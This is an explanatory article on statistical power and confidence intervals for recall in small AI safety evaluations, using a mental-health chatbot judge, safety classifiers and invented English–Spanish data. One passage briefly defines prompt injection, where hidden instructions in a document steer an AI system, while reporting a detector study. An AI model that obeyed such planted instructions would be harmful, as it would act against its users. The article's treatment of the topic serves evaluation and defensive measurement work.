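# Statistical Power in Small Safety Evaluations: Reading Recall Differences from a Few Dozen Positives

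## What is recall, and why do safety tests have so few positives?

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves where a mistake could cause harm. Many of these evaluations test a detector, such as a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot, a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and raises an alarm, or a chatbot that should recognise a user in crisis. Testers collect examples, label each one as unsafe or safe, and measure recall, which is the share of unsafe examples the detector catches. Developers and auditors often report recall separately for different languages, topics or patient groups, because a detector with good recall overall can still miss many unsafe cases in one group.

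Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Safety tests often have low power to compare recall between groups, because recall depends only on the unsafe examples, and there are usually few of them. A gap that looks large in percentage points may be based on a few dozen cases, sometimes fewer than ten.

### The four outcomes

A detector usually gives each example a score, and the system flags every example that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Since each flagged or passed example is actually either unsafe or safe, there are four possible outcomes.

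In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000 real ones, and clinicians labelled each for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury without seeing the system's verdict. A language-model judge had read each conversation four times. It flagged a conversation if at least three of the four readings raised a concern.

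| | Really at risk | Really not at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flagged it | 6 (caught) | 5 (wrongly flagged) |
| Judge passed it | 0 (missed) | 589 (correctly passed) |
| Total | 6 | 594 |

A positive is an example that really is unsafe, whatever score the system gave it, so one that the judge missed would still be a positive. For Ash, a positive is a conversation with signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, and there were six.

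Recall is the share of all positives that the system catches, here 6 out of 6, or 100%. Medical papers call this sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that the system wrongly flags, here 5 out of 594, or 0.8%. Google's machine learning course defines both the same way and notes that each value applies only at a single fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of positives caught, but it usually adds false alarms. In one batch of 10,000 Ash conversations, the judge flagged 576 on at least one of its four readings. Raising the threshold to three readings would have cut that to 258.

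Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. A judge that flagged nothing would have been right about 594 of the 600 conversations (99%) but would have missed every person at risk.

### A gap between two languages

A subgroup is a group of test cases that share some feature, such as a language, a topic or a type of patient. In an invented example, a classifier scores requests to a chatbot from 0 to 10 and flags those that score 7 or more. Its test set has 5,000 requests, of which 54 are unsafe (30 in English and 24 in Spanish).

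| Invented data | Positives | Caught | Missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Spanish | 24 | 18 | 6 | 75% |

The share of unsafe requests that the classifier caught was 15 percentage points higher in English. Would that gap remain if the developer could test the classifier on every unsafe request people might send in the two languages?

Of the 5,000 requests in the test set, 4,946 are safe and play no part in either recall figure. Spanish recall is measured on just 24 unsafe requests. Adding another 10,000 safe Spanish requests would make the false positive rate more precise but leave Spanish recall just as uncertain. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) likewise note in *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models across patient groups, that the sample size that matters when comparing true positive rates is the number of positives in the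 smaller group, whatever the group's total size.

### Why positives are scarce

Most messages to AI systems are harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and about 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the figures.

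If 1% of examples are unsafe, a random sample needs about 10,000 examples to contain 100 positives. At 0.05% it needs about 200,000, and at 0.01% about a million. Medical studies of diagnostic tests have long dealt with the same problem. In one worked example, Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, calls for 395 patients to estimate a test's sensitivity with reasonable precision when 40% of patients have the disease. Of those patients, 158 would have the disease. If only 1% had it, finding 158 would take about 15,800 patients.

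Someone also has to read the examples, and for many kinds of harm that person is an expert. The clinicians in the Ash study read 100 conversations for every positive they found. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the price of expert labels is a main reason specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. One of their examples is a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or roughly $4,000 per contract.

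Experts also disagree, so a careful test needs at least two opinions on each example. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on sensitive conversations, and those who rated the chatbot's responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had two clinicians label the same 94 items for a mental-health guardrail. Because the two disagreed, 52 of the items went to a tie-breaking procedure agreed in advance. The medication check, one of four safety checks, had only five positive items, and Lyu and colleagues mark its agreement figure as fragile.

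Evaluators can get more positives for the same money, but each method has a drawback. One method is to label only examples that look suspicious. In the Ash study, clinicians also reviewed 344 conversations that the judge had flagged but a separate safety classifier had passed. They confirmed a risk in 80 of them, or nearly one in four, compared with one in a hundred in the random sample. But these 80 can't be used to estimate how much the judge misses, because the judge had flagged all of them. To estimate the judge's recall, Stamatis and colleagues had to use the random sample of 600, which contained six positives.

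Researchers can also write the missing positives. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built a detector for urgent queries from cancer patients, starting from 79,658 real searches on a Czech cancer centre's website. After a language model had picked out and graded about 10,000 of them, the team had 28 clear medical emergencies and two statements of suicidal intent. They filled the gaps with synthetic queries, which make up about 97% of the suicidal-intent queries in their evaluation pool. The synthetic queries turned out to be easier. The language models used for comparison agreed with the oncologists' grades much more closely on them than on the real queries. Recall measured on written positives may therefore overstate the system's recall on real ones.

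In the same study, the new detector missed none of the 28 real emergencies, while an existing guard model missed eight, for a recall of 71%. Oncologists had labelled only nine emergencies, and the guard model missed one of those, for a recall of 89%. The two figures differ by nearly 18 points for the same model on the same kind of query. The labels came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap, but with only nine positives, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

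Splitting by subgroup then divides whatever positives there are. In the invented example, 54 positives became 30 and 24. If the developer also wanted to compare four topics within each language, and the positives fell evenly, there would be six unsafe Spanish requests per topic. Small subgroups make the sampling problem worse as well. If a tenth of all requests are in Spanish and 1% of those are unsafe, a random sample needs 100,000 requests to contain 100 Spanish positives. (The developer can deliberately collect more Spanish requests, which helps, though 10,000 of them would still need labels.)

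A large test set can still have very few examples of one category. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tested a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document so that an AI system will follow them. The test set had 659 records, of which 342 were safe, 311 were malicious and six were "suspicious". Recall on the malicious records was 99.4%, which is based on plenty of data. The detector correctly labelled only one of the six suspicious records, giving a recall of 17%, which Rai calls too noisy to trust. That figure also depends heavily on what counts as a catch. The detector labelled four of the other five suspicious records as malicious, so if any alarm counted, recall would be five out of six, or 83%.

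### Chance, intervals, p values and power

The 24 unsafe Spanish requests in the invented example are one sample of all the unsafe Spanish requests people might send. A second sample of 24 would have a different mix of easy and hard requests, and the classifier would probably catch a different number, which is called sampling variation. If the classifier's true recall in Spanish were 80%, it would catch about 19 of 24 on average. In about four samples out of five, it would catch between 17 and 21, so the reported recall could easily be 71% or 88% with no change in the classifier.

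The classifier caught 45 of the 54 unsafe requests, or 83%. If recall had been equal in both languages, it would have caught 25 of the English requests and 20 of the Spanish ones. It actually caught 27 and 18, so the 15-point gap in recall comes from two extra catches in English and two fewer in Spanish.

Statisticians have three standard tools for judging how strong a conclusion a result like this can support. People often misread all three, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common mistakes.

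A **confidence interval** is a range of plausible values for the true recall, or for the true gap. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% is the method's success rate across samples, and nobody can tell from one interval alone whether it contains the true value. For the Ash judge's perfect score of six out of six, the 95% interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. It is that wide because a judge with a true recall of only 55% would still catch all six about once in 36 tries.

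A **p value** is calculated by assuming that there is no true difference. In the invented example, suppose recall is the same in English and Spanish. The p value is how often samples of 30 and 24 positives would then show a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, by chance. A small p value means the data would be unusual if recall were equal, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p value is at or below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation already assumes chance alone produced the gap, so a p value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that luck produced it. The calculation also assumes that the sampling was fair and that nobody chose to report this comparison because its gap looked impressive.

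**Power** is worked out before the test is run. Suppose the true recall is 90% in English and 75% in Spanish, and we could repeat the test many times, each time with 30 new English positives and 24 new Spanish ones. Power is the share of those tests in which the p value would be at or below the cut-off. It is always stated for a true gap of a particular size, because a test that would nearly always detect a 50-point gap may nearly always miss a 5-point one.

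Low power matters most when a test finds no difference. According to Roy and colleagues, an audit that reports no disparity has at least three possible explanations: recall may really be equal, the auditors may have examined features unrelated to the gap, or one group may have had too few cases for a gap to show up. A reader can't tell from the audit's output which is true. Too few cases can be the explanation even for well-known benchmarks that compare whole models rather than subgroups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds that, at an unsafe rate of 1%, none of eight evaluation suites has an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate is half another's.

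## How much does one more positive change recall?

With n positives, recall can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. In the invented example, each of the 24 unsafe Spanish requests accounts for 4.2 percentage points of Spanish recall, and each of the 30 English ones accounts for 3.3 points of English recall. Detecting four more or four fewer Spanish requests would change Spanish recall by more than the 15-point gap between the languages.

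Subgroups of different sizes also have different possible recall values. English recall was 27 out of 30, or 90%, which is impossible with 24 positives. The nearest Spanish results are 21 out of 24 (87.5%) and 22 out of 24 (91.7%), so some gap was certain once English recall was 90%. With 30 and 24 positives, the two recalls can be equal only at the seven multiples of one sixth from 0% to 100%, and with 29 and 24, only at 0% and 100%. A gap of two or three points between small subgroups may come only from their different denominators.

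### Adding one positive

Suppose the classifier has caught k of n positives, so that recall is r = k/n, and the developer then finds one more unsafe request. If the classifier catches it, recall changes by

(k + 1)/(n + 1) − k/n = (n − k)/(n(n + 1)) = (1 − r)/(n + 1).

If the classifier misses it, recall changes by

k/(n + 1) − k/n = −k/(n(n + 1)) = −r/(n + 1).

| Invented data | Now | After one more catch | After one more miss |
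| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 27/30 = 90% | 28/31 = 90.3% | 27/31 = 87.1% |
| Spanish | 18/24 = 75% | 19/25 = 76% | 18/25 = 72% |

In Spanish, one more miss lowers recall three times as much as one more catch raises it, and in English nine times as much. Recall is an average in which each catch counts as 100% and each miss as 0%, so a new case pulls the average towards its own value. At 90% recall, as in English, a catch is only 10 points from the average, while a miss is 90 points away. Recall doesn't tend to fall as testers add cases, because if the true recall is 90%, catches are nine times as common as misses and the two effects cancel out on average.

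The imbalance is greatest for a perfect score. The Ash judge caught all six positives, so a seventh would either leave its recall at 100% or cut it to 86%.

One more request in either language would leave the recall gap between 12.1 and 18 points. English would still be ahead, but a single request could noticeably change the size of its lead.

### Changing a label

Recall can also change when a reviewer relabels an existing request. If a reviewer decides that one of the six Spanish requests the classifier missed was safe, that request no longer counts as a positive, and Spanish recall rises to 18 out of 23, or 78.3%. If the reviewer instead relabels a caught request as safe, recall falls to 17 out of 23, or 73.9%, and the catch becomes a false alarm. In general, removing a miss from the positives raises recall by r/(n − 1), and removing a catch lowers it by (1 − r)/(n − 1). Relabeling a request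 from safe to unsafe has the same effect as adding a positive, so if the classifier missed that request, Spanish recall falls to 72%.

Reviewers often change labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators re-judged prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for safety classifiers. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, from safe to harmful more often than ordinary prompts (18.7% versus 7.0%).

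When positives are rare, even a tiny rate of labeling errors among the safe examples can noticeably change recall. The invented test set has 4,946 requests labeled safe. If one in a thousand is actually unsafe, there are about five more positives, and most of them are probably misses, since a good classifier passes nearly everything labeled safe. If all five were missed Spanish requests, Spanish recall would be 18 out of 29 (62%) and the gap would grow to 28 points. If all five were missed English requests, English recall would be 27 out of 35 (77%) and the gap would shrink to 2 points.

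It also matters which examples the reviewers recheck. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a safety classifier from Astroware AI, describes a review of the classifier's remaining errors on public benchmarks, which found that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a similar check on another classifier, in which a substantial share of the apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. For example, some prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft were labeled safe.

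These reviewers may well be right about the individual labels, but a review that covers only errors can never lower recall. A miss that turns out to be safe drops out of the calculation, and a false alarm that turns out to be unsafe becomes a catch. Nobody checks for catches that were really safe, or for unsafe examples that both the classifier and the benchmark labelled safe, either of which could lower recall. In the invented example, if reviewers rechecked only the six Spanish misses and found three of them safe, Spanish recall would rise to 18 out of 21, or 86%. The gap would fall from 15 points to about 4 without anyone checking the English labels. A fairer review would cover both languages, include requests that the classifier got right, and hide the classifier's verdicts from the reviewers.

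### How many cases would change the verdict?

*The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) proposed the Fragility Index to describe how much a medical trial's result depends on a few cases. The index is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to stop being significant.

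"The Statistical Significance of Randomized Controlled Trial Results Is Frequently Fragile" compares two imaginary drug trials. In the first, one of 100 patients on the drug has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on a placebo. In the second, the figures are 200 of 4,000 and 250 of 4,000. Both trials have a p value of 0.02. One more heart attack in the first trial's drug group would raise its p value to 0.06, so its fragility count is one. One more in the second trial's drug group would make no meaningful difference to its p value.

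Walsh and colleagues then worked out the count for 399 trials from leading medical journals. The median was eight, and a quarter of the trials had a count of three or less. One trial of magnesium for heart attacks had 2,316 patients and a count of one, and a later trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

Results from very large datasets can also depend on a few data points if the contest is close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models. Removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their influence, changed which model ranked first.

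The gap in the invented example is not statistically significant, so the useful count is how many outcomes would have to change to make it significant. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial Results* (Khan, Fonarow and colleagues, 2020) reports this count for 167 trials, again with a median of eight. For trials with p values between 0.06 and 0.10, the median was three.

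| Invented data | English | Spanish | p value (Fisher's exact test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original result | 27/30 | 18/24 | 0.16 |
| One more Spanish miss | 27/30 | 17/24 | 0.089 |
| Two more Spanish misses | 27/30 | 16/24 | 0.046 |
| Two fewer English misses | 29/30 | 18/24 | 0.036 |

Changing one result cannot bring the p value below 0.05, but changing two can, so the fragility count is two. If the classifier had caught 16 Spanish requests, the developer could have reported a significant difference, but one more catch would have made the difference nonsignificant.

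Condon, Sexton and colleagues (2020) found in *The weakness of fragility index exposed* that the count largely follows the p value. In their simulations of trials with 80% power, the median count was only four, so a low count is normal even for a well-planned trial. Potter (2020) argues in *Dismantling the Fragility Index* that the count unfairly penalises small trials, because having fewer events is no reason to trust a small trial less than a large one if both are free of bias and reach the same p value.

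The cases that would have to change may also be unusual. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, give an example of an 800-patient trial in which changing seven patients' outcomes would make the result significant. All seven would have to come from the same 15 patients, who make up 1.9% of the trial. Their alternative measure is the smallest number of patients for which more than half of all possible selections of that size could reverse the result.

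Khan and colleagues restrict the idea to randomised trials, because elsewhere the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the treatment. Alexander and colleagues are open to using it across the sciences. Languages are not randomly assigned to requests in a safety test, so the count can't help explain why recall differs, but it can show how few cases the verdict depends on, which matters when some cases are in doubt.

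Walsh and colleagues found that, among trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 53% had lost more patients than their fragility count. A safety test has disputed labels instead of lost patients. These can't be compared directly with the count, because relabelling a positive as safe removes it from the recall calculation and doesn't turn a catch into a miss. Potter recommends replacing the count with sensitivity analysis, which here would mean recalculating both recalls with the disputed labels settled each way. If the gap disappears under some reasonable set of labels, the developer should say so.

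### Pass marks

Many safety tests set a minimum recall, and one positive case can also decide whether a system passes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a correction layer that reverses a safety classifier's verdicts when they are probably wrong. When the classifier's traffic changes, an updated system must pass a check on 300 labelled examples before deployment. In one instance, it needed a low enough false positive rate and a recall of at least 76.05%, five points below its earlier level.

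The 300 examples included 47 unsafe ones, and each one caught added 2.13 percentage points of recall. A system that caught 36 would pass with 76.6%, while one that caught 35 would fail with 74.5%. Sandoval and Topcu trained five versions of the classifier further on the same 480 examples, using a different random seed for each. With the correction layer added, four versions passed and the fifth failed by one unsafe example, as did the original classifier with an updated correction layer.

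Sandoval and Topcu also tested the same systems on 2,820 examples, of which 573 were unsafe, so each unsafe example was worth only 0.17 percentage points of recall. All five retrained versions passed, with an average recall of 79.2%, and so did the original classifier with its correction layer, at 78.4%. They call its earlier failure "a granularity effect" of the small test and accept that the extra training may not have been needed.

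Chance is part of the explanation, along with the size of the steps. If the original system's true recall were 78.4%, it would still catch 35 or fewer of 47 positives about three times in ten. Even the larger test couldn't establish whether true recall was above or below the pass mark, because its 95% confidence interval of 74.8% to 81.5% included that mark.

A pass mark can also flag one subgroup more often than another even when the classifier works equally well on both. Suppose true recall is 90% in every subgroup, and an auditor investigates any subgroup that scores below 80%. With ten positives, a subgroup scores below 80% if the classifier catches seven or fewer, which happens 7% of the time. With nine positives, catching seven gives a score of 77.8%, and the classifier catches seven or fewer 23% of the time. The auditor would therefore investigate a subgroup with nine positives about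 three times as often as one with ten.

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that jumps like this affect many common metrics, including accuracy, precision and recall. They call this sample-size-induced bias. The name can mislead, because recall measured on nine positives is still right on average. Sample size affects which scores are possible and how often each one occurs, and this can create or hide an apparent difference between groups.

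In experiments on US criminal risk scores and income data, Briscoe and colleagues drew random samples of 5 to 150 people from each group. The bias was significant below 50 people and negligible at around 100. Those sample sizes include both positives and negatives, and between 31% and 42% of people in the criminal risk data were positives. For a rare harm, 100 examples would be far too few because they would include far fewer positives.

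A sample that small might easily have no positives, which makes recall undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Briscoe and colleagues count 286 ways to divide ten examples among the four outcomes, 11 of which contain no positives. When harms are rare, samples with no positives are much more common than 11 in 286. If 1% of Spanish requests are unsafe, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If software prints 0% recall for such a sample, the model would appear to have missed every unsafe Spanish request when it wasn't tested on any.

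Briscoe and colleagues steady the figures for small groups by adding a few imaginary cases to each one, in the proportions found in the other groups. This brought the scores closer to the full group's score in every experiment they ran. A developer could adapt the idea by adding ten imaginary positives to the Spanish data, nine caught and one missed, to match English recall. Spanish recall would rise to 27 out of 34, or 79.4%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 10.6. The new figure may be a better estimate of Spanish recall if the classifier works similarly in both languages, but it is a poor way to test whether the classifier does, because adding the imaginary cases means assuming that Spanish resembles English.

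## How uncertain is a recall figure from a few dozen positives?

In the invented example, the classifier caught 27 of 30 unsafe English requests, or 90%, but its true recall could be quite a bit higher or lower. Several formulas give a confidence interval for such a figure, and the best-known one works badly with a few dozen positives.

As before, the classifier catches k of n positives, and r = k/n is the observed recall.

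### The textbook interval

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much recall typically varies from one sample to the next. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. For English, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%.

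The Wald formula gives an impossible upper limit, above 100%, whenever a classifier misses one, two or three of 14 or more positives, which a good classifier will often do. The formula does even worse with a perfect score. If the classifier caught all 30 requests, r(1 − r) would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 30 requests can't prove that it never misses.

Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% doesn't fix it, because the lower limit is often too high as well. Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true value. If true recall were 90%, Wald intervals from 30 positives would have a coverage of only 81% instead of the intended 95%. The main reason is that the classifier would catch 29 or 30 of the 30 in about 18% of samples, and both results give an interval that lies entirely above 90%. If true recall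 were 75%, intervals from 24 positives would have a coverage of 94%, so the same formula can be fine for one subgroup and poor for another.

More positives don't reliably improve coverage, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. At a true recall of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 positives but 92.8% with 98. At a true recall of 99.5%, it drops from 94.5% with 591 positives to 79.2% with 592. The drop happens because the interval for a classifier that misses exactly one positive just includes 99.5% in the first case and just excludes it in the second.

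Textbooks often attach a condition, such as at least five or ten expected successes and as many expected failures. Brown and colleagues checked the conditions in 11 popular textbooks and found them unreliable. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50%, the expected 20 successes and 20 failures meet such a condition, yet coverage is only 91.9%.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed recall, which is why a perfect score gives an error of zero. Wilson's method tries out every possible true recall p and calculates the standard error from p instead. If the observed recall is within 1.96 of those standard errors, p belongs in the interval:

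|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Here z is 1.96, so z² is 3.84.

| Invented data | English (27/30) | Spanish (18/24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre: (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) | 28.92/33.84 = 85.46% | 19.92/27.84 = 71.55% |
| Under the square root: k(n − k)/n + 0.96 | 2.7 + 0.96 = 3.66 | 4.5 + 0.96 = 5.46 |
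| Half-width: 1.96 × √(line above)/(n + 3.84) | 11.08 points | 16.45 points |
| Interval | 74.4% to 96.5% | 55.1% to 88.0% |

The English result is easy to check. If true recall were 74.4%, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and the observed 90% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true value. If true recall were 96.5%, the standard error would be only 3.3 points, and 90% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true value. The interval extends further below the observed recall than above it because the standard error is larger at the lower end.

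The centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the recall the classifier would have had if it had caught two more positives and missed two more. Adding these four cases shifts the centre much more in a small sample than in a large one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with a recall of 88%. With 300 positives, the Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, so the choice hardly matters. With 30 positives, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

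The Wilson interval contains the true recall less often than it should when that recall is very close to 100%. A classifier that catches 29 of 30 positives gets an interval of 83.3% to 99.4%. If its true recall were slightly above 99.4%, a single miss would be enough for the interval to exclude it, and the method's coverage would be about 84%. Brown and colleagues describe this problem and a correction for it, but they still recommend the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for samples of 40 or fewer.

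### The Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible number of catches instead of the bell curve. For English, where the classifier caught 27 of 30, the lower limit is 73.5%, the true recall at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 27 or more. The upper limit is 97.9%, the true recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 27 or fewer.

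An exact 95% interval method produces intervals that contain the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever that recall is. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. However, the intervals are usually wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless someone really needs the guarantee.

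A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible recall was before the test. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating this prior with k catches and n − k misses gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For English, the distribution is Beta(28, 4) and the interval is 74.2% to 96.4%.

Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true recall, if one accepts the prior. Its coverage may still be below 95% for some values of the true recall.

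| Invented data | English (27/30) | Spanish (18/24) | Coverage with 30 positives if true recall is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 79.3% to 100.7% | 57.7% to 92.3% | 81% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 55.1% to 88.0% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 53.3% to 90.2% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 54.9% to 87.9% | 97% |

The last three methods differ by less than three points at either end, while the intervals themselves are 22 to 37 points wide. By any of them, the classifier might catch nearly all unsafe English requests or only three-quarters of them. In Spanish it might catch nearly nine in ten or not many more than half. If the developer needed a recall of at least 80%, this test couldn't establish that the classifier reaches it in either language. (The English and Spanish intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the gap is real, which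 takes an interval for the difference itself.)

Halving the width of these ranges takes about four times as many positives. If the classifier had caught 108 of 120 English requests, also 90%, the Wilson interval would run from 83.3% to 94.2%.

### Tests on simulated data

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods for language-model evaluations. The "CLT" in their title is the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. The Wald interval relies on this theorem.

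The paper simulated models whose true accuracy was known. It drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 datasets per accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. It counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. The arithmetic is the same for recall, with positives in place of questions and catches in place of correct answers.

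The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their intended coverage at all four sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Coverage of the Wald intervals was well below the intended level on small datasets, and even with 100 questions the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The faults expected from the Wald formula also appeared on real benchmarks. On a 20-question test of tool use, some Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

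The bootstrap, a popular method, also did badly. It draws thousands of new samples from the existing data, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of their results as the interval, so it can't account for cases missing from the original sample. If the classifier caught all 30 positives, every new sample would also contain 30 catches, and the interval would again have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each dataset, so a shortage of resamples wasn't the problem.

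Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score, and both take only a line or two of code. They agree that the Wald interval is fine if the sample is large enough, but point out that nobody can easily say in advance how large that is, and that the alternatives do no worse on large samples. The Bayesian methods are also fast, with their slowest calculation taking a fifth of a second.

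A more serious objection is that the answer depends on the prior. A prior can act like a set of imaginary cases, so a confident developer could use one to raise the estimate of Spanish recall without any new data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior to keep the developer's beliefs out of the estimate. They accept that a well-informed prior could narrow the intervals, but point out that reliable prior information is rarely available and that a poor choice would introduce bias.

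Their main experiment can't fully answer this objection, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. That guarantees Bayesian intervals the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while still assuming a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets, but the excess width shrank quickly as the datasets grew. They also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each setting, and got similar results. For a safety test, an interval that is somewhat too wide is a much smaller problem than one that is too narrow.

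The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives slightly more weight than the uniform prior to recall values near 0% and 100%. The interval based on it is the other method that Brown and colleagues recommend for small samples. In the invented example, that interval is 75.7% to 97.1% for English and 55.6% to 88.8% for Spanish. Each endpoint is within two percentage points of the one from the uniform prior.

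Later simulations agree on which methods to avoid. Anglin tested samples of 10 to 250 with true values from 50% to 95%, and found the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate. Adding one or two imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures before resampling improved the bootstrap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score with 15 to 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

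All these formulas assume that the positives are a random sample, independent of one another, and correctly labeled. If some positives are near-copies of one request, the intervals will be too narrow.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose the classifier had caught all 30 English requests. Its true miss rate, q, could still be above zero. The chance of no misses is 1 − q for one request and (1 − q)^n for n of them. To find the highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time, we solve

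(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in 30 positives, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true miss rate at about 3/30, or 10%. The exact equation gives 9.5%. A perfect score on 30 positives is therefore reasonable evidence that recall is above 90%, but poor evidence that it is above 95%. A single miss would raise the exact limit to 14.9%.

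The rule is too rough for very small samples. In the Ash study, the judge caught all six positives. The rule gives an upper limit of 50% on the miss rate, while the exact limit is 39%.

| Recall to be shown (with 95% confidence) | Positives needed, all of them caught |
| --- | --- |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

The rule of three sets only a lower limit on recall, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error at that end. The usual 95% intervals allow 2.5% at each end, so their lower limits are a little lower. For 30 out of 30, the limit is 88.6% by Wilson's method and 88.4% by Clopper–Pearson. It is 88.8% with the uniform prior and 92.0% with the Jeffreys prior, so the choice of prior matters more here than it did for 27 out of 30.

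Perfect scores on 30 cases appear in published work. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports how often responses from Claude, Gemini and GPT showed each of five indicators, with 30 responses for every combination of model and setting. Many of the results were 30 out of 30, each with a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. All the responses concerned a single scenario, and the paper warns against using the intervals to judge how the models would behave in others. Even a correct interval applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled.

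### An interval from six positives

Rai's evaluation of a prompt-injection detector is a good example of how to report recall for a very small class. The detector correctly labelled one of six "suspicious" records, and Rai gives the 17% recall together with the number of records and a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 56.4%. For the 311 malicious records, recall was 99.4%, with an interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. The intervals show that the test measured recall precisely for malicious records but hardly at all for suspicious ones. Rai also warns that the detector's overall accuracy of 97.4% is a poor guide to its performance on the suspicious class, since six records barely affect the overall figure.

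With so few records, the choice of method matters more. The Wald interval would run from −13% to 46%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.4% to 64%.

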